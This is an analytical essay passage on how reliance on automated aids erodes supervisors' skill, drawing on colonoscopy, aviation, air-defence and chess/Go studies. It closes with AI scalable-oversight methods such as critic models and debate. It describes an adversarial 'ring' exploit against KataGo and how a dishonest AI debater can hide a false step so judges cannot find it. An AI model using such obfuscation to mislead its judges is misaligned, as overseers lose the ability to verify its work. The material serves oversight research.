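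These figures depend on how many recommendations each supervisor sees. Steve Waldman, commenting on the Macroresilience essay, asked whether a pilot in charge of 50 drones would get enough practice at overriding them. A supervisor who saw 50,000 recommendations a year from an aid with a 0.1% error rate would meet 50 errors, as many as the supervisor of the 5% aid, but would have a fiftieth of the time for each recommendation. Macroresilience replied that large numbers would probably help if the pilot only answered distress signals from the drones. The pilot would then get practice only on faults the drones had detected, which are not the ones that most need a supervisor.

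The loop might also never start. A supervisor who checks the aid's answers properly is still practising, and may even learn a lot from an aid that points out things they would have missed. To find out how the aid affects supervisors' skill, researchers have to test them without it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

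Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In unassisted examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

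This result is worrying, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. But the comparison is not randomised, and much else changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload, rather than the AI, might explain the drop.

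The patients had changed too. More were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but their median age was three years lower, which should have reduced it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both sex and age, but they divided age only into over and under 60. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some confounding probably remains. She also points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

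The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if some of those earlier rates were high by chance.

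Even with the AI, the doctors' detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than before the AI arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Or perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, in which case the headline figure overstates how much skill the doctors lost.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The researchers argue that nothing else had changed the doctors' abilities, because people this experienced are unlikely to gain or lose much skill in so short a time. That seems right, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that they lost skill to the AI. The researchers suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. If so, the doctors still knew how to find an adenoma but made less effort, which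 would call for a different remedy than lost skill.

### The Norwegian and Japanese results

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian trial that most directly challenges the Polish study. Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

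| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors barely changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in this group. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI than before it. Part of that gain seems to have remained after the AI was removed, but this difference almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The doctors who did the fewest examinations in the last phase had found relatively few polyps from the start, so their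 smaller share of the examinations raised the group's average.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm might wear off once doctors stop using the AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) makes that explanation less convincing. It followed one Japanese hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without the AI did not decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving without it, and the weaker ones showed no significant change.

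Neither of these studies is conclusive. Neither had a group that never used AI, so what the doctors learned over time could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The experienced ones did not benefit from the AI even while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their judgement.

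There is even some evidence that learning with an aid can help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who start with an aid never learn the job.

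Colonoscopy is also a fairly mild test of whether automated aids erode skill. The doctor still steers the camera and looks at the bowel wall in every examination, while the AI adds marks to the picture. Doctors therefore get much more practice than supervisors whose aid makes the decision.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off the automatic systems in various combinations. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Only two ever practised with all the automatic guidance off, yet the group's instrument scanning and control handling were mostly intact. They strayed off course in only one of 48 airport arrivals flown without the autopilot or the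 flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. None of the 16 still practised the older method of navigating by radio beacons, without the computer's map. Flying that way, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five of 32 occasions, and the average miss was 4,686 feet. An error that large looks more like a forgotten step than clumsy flying. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures, then gave the pilots faulty instruments, and found that they had trouble recognising the failures too. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science, describing how a pilot keeps track of the flight.

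Attention seems to be part of the explanation. When an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time under full automation, compared with 6.9% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This is only a correlation among 16 volunteers, but it suggests that pilots get some practice from an automated flight only if they follow what the computer is doing.

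Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they got used to automation, so they could show that the pilots' skills were weak but not that they had declined. An older experiment fills some of that gap. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. These were much the same skills that Casner and colleagues found to be weak, although four months without flying is not the same as years of watching an autopilot.

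### An accounting firm and a programming experiment

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) comes closest to showing the whole process of skill loss. It describes an accounting firm that had long relied on software to manage fixed assets, the buildings and equipment whose value accountants write down year by year. When the firm stopped using the software, it found that its staff no longer knew how to do the work properly. The paper concludes that relying on the software had made people complacent about following what it was doing, keeping up their own competence and checking its output. Neither the staff nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running.

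The researchers studied only one firm and reconstructed events afterwards, without having tested anyone's skill at the start, so it would be risky to estimate from this case how often such losses happen. But nobody noticed the loss, so a manager who asks staff whether they could work without the software may get a confident but wrong answer.

An automated aid may also prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with Anthropic, had 52 mostly junior programmers complete a task with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster.

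People who used the assistant to explain things did better in the quiz than people who handed it the work. But they chose how to use it, and the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The experiment covered one short task, so it does not show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month. It does show that people can finish a job with an AI's help and come away understanding less of it, which will put them at a disadvantage if they then have to review the AI's code.

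### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

The strongest recent claim about lost skill concerns AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than its user can read, and it keeps asking for permission to continue, so the user tires and approves without looking closely. Because the agent does the work, the user also has fewer chances to search for evidence, consider alternatives and build up knowledge. The skills needed for checking therefore weaken, which makes each new plan harder to check.

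Some of the evidence that supervisors lose skill comes from measurements. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite brain recordings of people writing essays, which showed less connectivity in those who used a language model. But the weaker connectivity might only mean that these people had less to do, not that they had lost ability. Other evidence is weaker still, such as programmers' accounts of how stultifying it is to review an agent's work.

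The paper links users' fatigue to a lasting loss of skill in supervising agents mostly by analogy with pilots, plant operators and people using other kinds of AI. None of the studies in its main argument follows people who supervise agents for months and then tests whether they catch fewer mistakes. Shaw and Nave's experiments on "cognitive surrender", which the paper also cites, tested people only while the assistant was available. The paper also suggests that careless approvals could enter an agent's training and make its next version harder to oversee, but it presents this as a potential feedback loop and gives no example.

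The slogan also conflates letting an AI do your work with supervising it, and most of the evidence concerns the first. Mitchell and colleagues reply, reasonably, that the user of an agent does both. A programmer who lets an agent write code also reviews it. This reply is less useful for someone whose whole job is reviewing and who never wrote the code.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. It answers that a search engine returns pages for the reader to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupted their agent more often than beginners did may be an example of adaptation, though nobody knows how many of the agent's mistakes they missed.

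### If the aid is always there

Losing a skill often does no harm. Hardly anyone regrets being slow at long division, because a calculator is always available. Similarly, it may not matter whether a doctor can find adenomas unaided if the AI will be on for every examination.

Whether this objection is right depends on what we want from the supervisor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the aid fails, detecting the aid's errors and deciding whether to override them, and working with the aid so well that the pair outperform either alone. The objection has some force against the need to take over, at least if the aid never breaks down and its supplier never withdraws it. The accounting firm probably thought its aid met both conditions.

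Having the aid available doesn't help a supervisor detect its errors, because the supervisor has to overrule it while it is running normally and giving a wrong answer. To do that, the supervisor has to notice that something is off, have some idea of what a right answer would look like, know where to find evidence, and know how to step in, but doesn't have to be able to do the whole job by hand.

It matters a great deal whether the ability to judge a task fades along with the ability to do it. Judgment can certainly last longer. A retired footballer may be too slow for a professional match and still be an excellent coach. But the coach learned by playing, and gets a result every weekend. A supervisor who starts out with a nearly perfect aid gets neither the practice nor the regular feedback.

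The pilot results suggest that judgement may decline before the ability to do the task. The pilots could still fly the aeroplane but were weaker at tracking its position and recognising a faulty instrument, which are closer to the skills needed to overrule an aid. Shen and Tamkin's programmers likewise did worst on questions about errors. Neither study followed both abilities in the same people over time, so this order of decline is only a reasonable guess. A proper test would follow people who supervise one aid for a few years and regularly examine how well they do the task alone and how well they spot the aid's mistakes.

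Even a calculator is safe to rely on only because most people can still judge roughly what the answer should be. Someone who multiplies 48 by 52 and reads 24,960 on the screen ought to realise that the answer should be about 2,500 and that they mistyped. They probably learned what to expect by doing a lot of sums, though they do not need to be quick at long multiplication to notice the error.

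## What training can restore and what it cannot

The last premise of the argument against relying on training is that training cannot restore the competence needed to overrule an automated aid. This premise is hard to judge as stated because trainers use several methods, and each builds a different skill. For example, practice at flying by hand maintains a pilot's ability to fly, but it may do little to help the pilot notice that an instrument is wrong.

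### Practice without the aid

The obvious remedy for a fading skill is to have people do the job themselves from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in every shift. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual on their own initiative.

Unaided practice maintains people's ability to do a task, so it makes sense only if they can do the task reasonably well by hand. A doctor can read a scan alone, but no crew can shoot down a large salvo of ballistic missiles without a computer. The colonoscopy studies offer mixed hints about how well such practice works, though neither set out to test it. The Japanese doctors regularly worked without AI and maintained their detection rate, but the Polish doctors' rate fell even though they also did some examinations without it.

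At best, practice will return most supervisors to the accuracy they had before the aid arrived, and the owners may have bought the aid because that accuracy was too low. If a supervisor's accuracy has slipped from 85% to 75% and practice fully restores it, a 95% accurate aid will still be right most of the time when the two disagree.

A simulator lets people practise on faults that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. How much they learn seems to depend on whether they know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots regularly rehearse. When an emergency came as it did in training, the pilots responded well and in similar ways. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were worse and varied a great deal. They had little practice at recognising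 an emergency.

*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman et al., 2018) compared two groups of ten pilots and found that those who had practised on varied, unpredictable exercises did better in a surprise test. The U.S. Navy reached a similar view after one of its cruisers, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007), more than ten years of research convinced the Navy that its air defence crews had to practise adapting to ambiguous situations as whole teams.

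Practice at wartime intensity is hard to arrange. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, suggest that Patriot crews might make fewer errors of judgement if they often worked at that level, but add that peacetime training often falls short of it.

### Letting people see the aid fail

Supervisors who know the job well may still stop checking the aid. Trainers can respond by letting them experience its failures. This teaches supervisors to keep looking at the evidence, so it works only if they have evidence and know how to read it.

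Psychologists in Berlin have tested the idea with a simulated spacecraft. Participants monitor the cabin air, while an aid raises the alarm and diagnoses the fault when something breaks. Participants can also check tank levels, gas flows and graphs themselves. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students learned to run this system. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training.

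Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned evidently learned very little from the warning, but they learned from one real failure most of what the others had learned in training.

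Seeing missed alarms did not protect the students against wrong diagnoses. At the end of the session, the aid reported a fault but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students followed it, in about equal numbers from both groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those trainees checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but apparently did not watch more closely for missed alarms. The researchers therefore recommend that trainees experience failures of each of an aid's main functions. This is sensible, but it makes training long if the aid has many functions.

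*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 students. Half of them received a false diagnosis from the aid early in the session. All of them then received a run of correct diagnoses, followed by a final false one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Whether the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference.

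These results seem to conflict with the best-known review of the subject, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even among experts. Manzey also worked on both experiments, so he presumably saw no contradiction. Training can make an error much rarer without preventing it, and the failed warning is consistent with the review's conclusion about instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a supervisor's attention, and training does not remove those tasks.

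The students had an easier job than many real supervisors. They had learned to diagnose the faults by hand, they could look up every reading they needed, and the last failure came within about two hours of the first, with no retest six months later. Even under these conditions, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong, and four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw.

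### Deciding before seeing the aid's answer

An organisation can also build practice into daily work by making supervisors commit to an answer before they see the aid's. They then have to think about each case instead of copying the aid. This works only if they have the time and can reach an answer worth comparing with the aid's. It also means they do much of the work the aid was supposed to save them.

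Zana Buçinca and her co-authors tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

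| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Designs meant to make people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People's success on the questions that the AI got wrong more than tripled with the designs that made them think, although people who never saw the AI did much better still. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the designs must have made people less accurate where the AI was right. By a rough calculation, they picked the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. An organisation that fears missed errors most would probably accept that trade, but everyone in the experiment would have scored higher by always taking the AI's suggestion.

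The published figures combine the three designs, so they don't show the effect of answering first alone. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it also cannot show whether answering first preserves skill over the years, which may be its greatest benefit. The researchers also expected people to like the more demanding designs less, which matters if staff are to use one permanently.

A cheaper version would use a random sample of cases. Suppose a supervisor who is 85% accurate answers first on 1,000 cases a year, and the aid is 95% accurate. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 185 cases, and the supervisor will be right in about 42 of those. If an expert settles the disagreements, the organisation will find most of the aid's 50 errors in the sample, and the supervisor will get feedback. The organisation would find fewer errors if the two tended to make the same mistakes.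 It would also see whether disagreements were becoming more common, which could mean that the aid or the supervisor had got worse.

### Planting faults in live work

People expect the aid to fail in a training room, but fault insertion can also test them during real work, when they don't expect a failure. Airports have done something like this for years with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying the threat was artificial, whether or not they spotted it.

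Training for screeners aims to keep them looking for something they almost never see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed why this is hard in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and his co-authors partly reduced the problem with short bursts of practice that included many targets and full feedback, which helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again.

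One explanation for the extra misses is that people become less willing to report a target, not less able to tell one from clutter. If so, planted targets may work mostly by making screeners more suspicious. Airports can tolerate this because a false alarm usually means a bag search, but the supervisor of a very accurate aid has less room for extra suspicion.

Bainbridge opposed artificial failures because she thought operators would stop trusting the computer. She cites an experiment by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Reichenbach and colleagues found some support for her worry. A single early failure sharply reduced students' trust, and after 20 correct diagnoses it was still lower than that of students who had seen no failure. But in this experiment the loss of trust did more good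 than harm, since the students who trusted the aid less checked it more thoroughly, without taking measurably longer, and followed fewer wrong diagnoses.

Threat image projection mostly avoids the problem of trust because the artificial bomb isn't a failure of the X-ray machine, and the screener soon learns that it was a test. An organisation that plants errors among an aid's recommendations could likewise tell supervisors afterwards which ones it had planted. That ought to protect their trust in the aid's genuine answers, though confirming this would take a long trial.

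A more serious problem is that missing a planted fault can be dangerous. It does no harm at an airport, because there is no bomb in the bag, but in air defence someone could die, as the F-18's pilot did because of a false missile track. Air defence crews can therefore meet planted faults safely only in exercises, where they know that no real aircraft is at risk.

### How many faults does a test need?

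Planted faults are also useful for measuring how many errors a supervisor catches, which is very hard to do with natural errors alone. Suppose an organisation thinks its supervisors catch about 60% of an aid's errors and wants to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of errors it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected catch rate and d is the margin. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.1, n comes to about 92.

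If the aid makes one error per 1,000 recommendations, a supervisor would have to judge about 92,000 real cases to encounter 92 errors. At 1,000 cases a week, that takes nearly two years. Somebody would also have to check tens of thousands of accepted recommendations to find the errors the supervisor missed. If the organisation planted one fault in every 50 cases, the supervisor would encounter 92 faults in less than five weeks, and the organisation would know where they were.

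Detecting a decline takes more faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, the organisation would need about 385 faults before the fall and another 385 after it. At one natural error per 1,000 cases, collecting that many would take about 770,000 cases.

A catch rate for planted faults may also overstate the supervisor's skill. In the five-week test, about 20 of every 21 errors would be artificial, and Wolfe's experiments suggest that people find more targets when targets are common. The planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005) examined whether airports could use projected threats to assess individual screeners. They recommended pooling a lot of data and using a large library of images that represents the real threats, and they noted that an image's difficulty depends on the object,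 the angle and the clutter in the bag. The test also has to count how many correct recommendations the supervisor rejects, since someone who rejects everything will catch every fault.

### The Army's Patriot trainer

After the shootdowns of 2003, Army investigators complained that Patriot crews had learned drills instead of judgement. The Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences later tried to teach judgement directly. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, describe computer exercises for new crew members. They built the exercises around difficult situations suggested by experienced Patriot soldiers. Some of these situations might take years to come up in ordinary service.

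The trainee defends friendly troops in a fictional war, set in the southeastern United States so that the exercises could remain unclassified. Each of the five modules shows a series of still radar pictures and a page of facts about the enemy, the terrain, the battery's equipment and the time available. The trainee chooses a response or ranks several, then picks the facts that mattered most. The program compares these choices with those agreed on by a small panel of Patriot soldiers, mostly instructors. Later modules are harder and give less feedback, and a poor decision in them can lead to a catastrophe a few steps later.

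Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried the trainer in a single session and spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on it. Thirteen were tactical control assistants. None was a commissioned officer, although the officer in the control station typically makes the firing decision. Their average score was 76% on the first module and 64% on the second, then 53%, 42% and 48% on the three advanced ones. The problems became harder, which may explain the lower scores. Without a test beforehand or a comparison group, the scores can't show whether the soldiers improved.

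The evidence for improvement is the soldiers' own ratings. After the session, they rated their current skill in 11 areas and what they thought it had been before. The ratings rose in every area, and the rise was statistically significant in six, which mostly concerned setting priorities and anticipating the enemy. The rise narrowly missed significance for countering a wrong classification, the skill that matters most for avoiding another loss like the Tornado. Judging by their titles, none of the 15 problems was mainly about a classification error by the computer.

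Graves and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the soldiers' decisions would improve in real operations, and they would have liked a larger sample and a longer follow-up. Most of the soldiers found the scenarios realistic, but some disputed the panel's answers, and two were visibly frustrated. In one exercise, soldiers gave low priority to a swarm of attack drones that the panel considered a much greater threat.

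The trainer relies on experts to know the right answer, or at least a good one. That is reasonable when the task is to decide which of several attackers to deal with first. But if the aid is more accurate than the experts, a trainee who learns to agree with them will also learn their mistakes.

Patriot soldiers seem to worry more about not understanding the system than about deferring to it. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, and automation bias came second from last. Warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried more about automation bias than the others did. The researchers suspect that people need to know the system well before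 they can see this danger, though the groups were too small to be sure. If they are right, urging novices to doubt the computer will achieve little until they have learned how it works.

### Failures nobody has found yet

Trainers can rehearse only the failures they know about, whether they use a simulator, a training session or planted faults. Practicing unaided and answering before seeing the aid's answer do not require knowing the failures in advance, but neither teaches a supervisor where the aid goes wrong. Hawley and Mares warn that adding the events of 2003 to Patriot exercises is not enough, because those events belong to a wider class of anomalies and the next war will bring others. They want crews to remember that the system is fallible without distrusting it altogether. But a crew that knows only that the system is sometimes wrong cannot tell which tracks it has misjudged.

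Chess and Go are good tests of how far a weaker party can learn to judge a stronger one, because programs play both games far better than any human and the rules settle who won. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and her co-authors looked for ideas in its play that leading human players might not have. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that seemed new compared with human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

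Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. All four did better on the new ones. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from AlphaZero's ideas, because there were so few players and no group practised without seeing the solutions. Still, it is encouraging that top players could apparently learn from a machine that had long since surpassed them.

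But the correct answer to each puzzle was the move AlphaZero had chosen, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with AlphaZero and could not learn to catch its mistakes. This kind of training might still help a supervisor, because someone who understands why an odd-looking recommendation is good is less likely to overrule it by mistake.

In Go, a much weaker player learned to exploit a superhuman program's mistakes. Tony Wang and his co-authors, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could easily beat it. Its main method is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save, and then loses all of it.

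Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick from the attacking program's games. He then beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help, the Financial Times reported in 2023. KataGo was still far better than him at ordinary Go, but he knew about this weakness and could see the ring on the board, so he could tell that KataGo was misjudging the position. His wins are good evidence that people can sometimes judge a system stronger than themselves.

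They are weaker evidence that people can find such flaws unaided. The attacking program found this one by playing an enormous number of games, each with a clear winner to show whether an attempt had worked. A similar search for flaws in an aid that writes military assessments would be much harder, because no rule determines which assessments are wrong. Pelrine could also steer each game towards the position he had prepared for, while a supervisor has to recognise the dangerous case whenever it arises.

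KataGo's developer responded by training the program on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and his co-authors tested that defence, repeated retraining against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning between 78% and 91% of their games.

Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the ring, so someone who understood the general idea might have recognised some of them. Memorised knowledge of the original moves would have been out of date as soon as the program changed. Keeping a course for supervisors current would therefore require a new search for weaknesses after every major update to the aid.

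## How AI researchers try to supervise systems stronger than their judges

Unlike pilots, who supervise a finished autopilot, the people who judge a language model's answers also help to build it, because developers train models partly on their judgments. Judges compare two answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, even if it is wrong. Researchers have therefore spent about ten years looking for ways to help people judge work they could not do themselves, a problem they call scalable oversight.

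*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for cases where people can judge a system's work well but don't have time to do so often. The owner of a cleaning robot could tell how well it had done by inspecting the house for a few hours, but not after each of the thousands of attempts it needs in order to learn. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a harder problem, supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A judge of such a system might be wrong even with unlimited time. Bainbridge's question was which decisions a person should accept from a machine that makes better decisions than they do. Here the machine may also be better at most of the skills the person would use to check it.

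To study the problem before it arises, Bowman and colleagues chose questions that a model answered better than ordinary participants but worse than experts, so the researchers knew the right answers. Participants could question the unreliable model in a chat. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided, which most of the pairings in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis did not achieve. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem because the questions were multiple-choice and the model was far weaker than today's.

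### Critics and debaters

One way to help a judge is to have a model list the flaws in an answer, which either it or another model wrote. The judge then examines each alleged flaw before grading the answer. This method assumes that a flaw is easy to confirm once pointed out, and that the model will point out the flaws that matter.

In 2022, William Saunders and his co-authors at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and his co-authors had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. They used this fault insertion to train a critic model instead of the human supervisor. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors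 working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

By then the critic was finding most of the errors and the person was mainly rejecting false alarms. That is useful, since false alarms can easily outnumber real ones when an aid makes few errors. But if the critic misses a flaw, the person probably will too.

In debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's arguments, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Training rewards the model that wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), assuming that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. If so, a judge who could never find the weak step in a long argument can rely on the opponent to point it out, and only has to decide whether that step is sound.

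Human judges did better with debate in early trials. Julian Michael and his co-authors (2023) had skilled human debaters argue about long stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert. Akbir Khan and his co-authors (2024) used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

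Both results make debate look somewhat more useful than it is. The single expert in the first trial argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges had an unusually bad adviser. In both trials, the debaters could also quote from a text that the judge had not seen, so debate supplied missing facts, which people can use even when they reason less well than the machine. Zachary Kenton and his co-authors tested more kinds of task in 2024, with AI models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had read something the judge had not, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information, which is closer to the position of a supervisor whose aid is better only at reasoning.

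A more recent trial tested judges who started with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and co-authors asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate between two AI advisers improved the judges' accuracy by 10% compared with a single adviser. The sceptics also improved, but less than the others.

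Debate also has a weakness that short trials about stories are unlikely to expose. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many steps, one of which must be wrong, but neither debater can say which. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge cannot tell from the objection whether the argument is sound.

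*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, offers a partial solution. One model breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true instead of finding the false one. The researchers prove that an honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one, provided the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Nobody knows whether real arguments about code or military intelligence are that stable. The theorem also assumes ideal players, so it doesn't show what a tired human judge will do.

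### Dividing the work, or the judges

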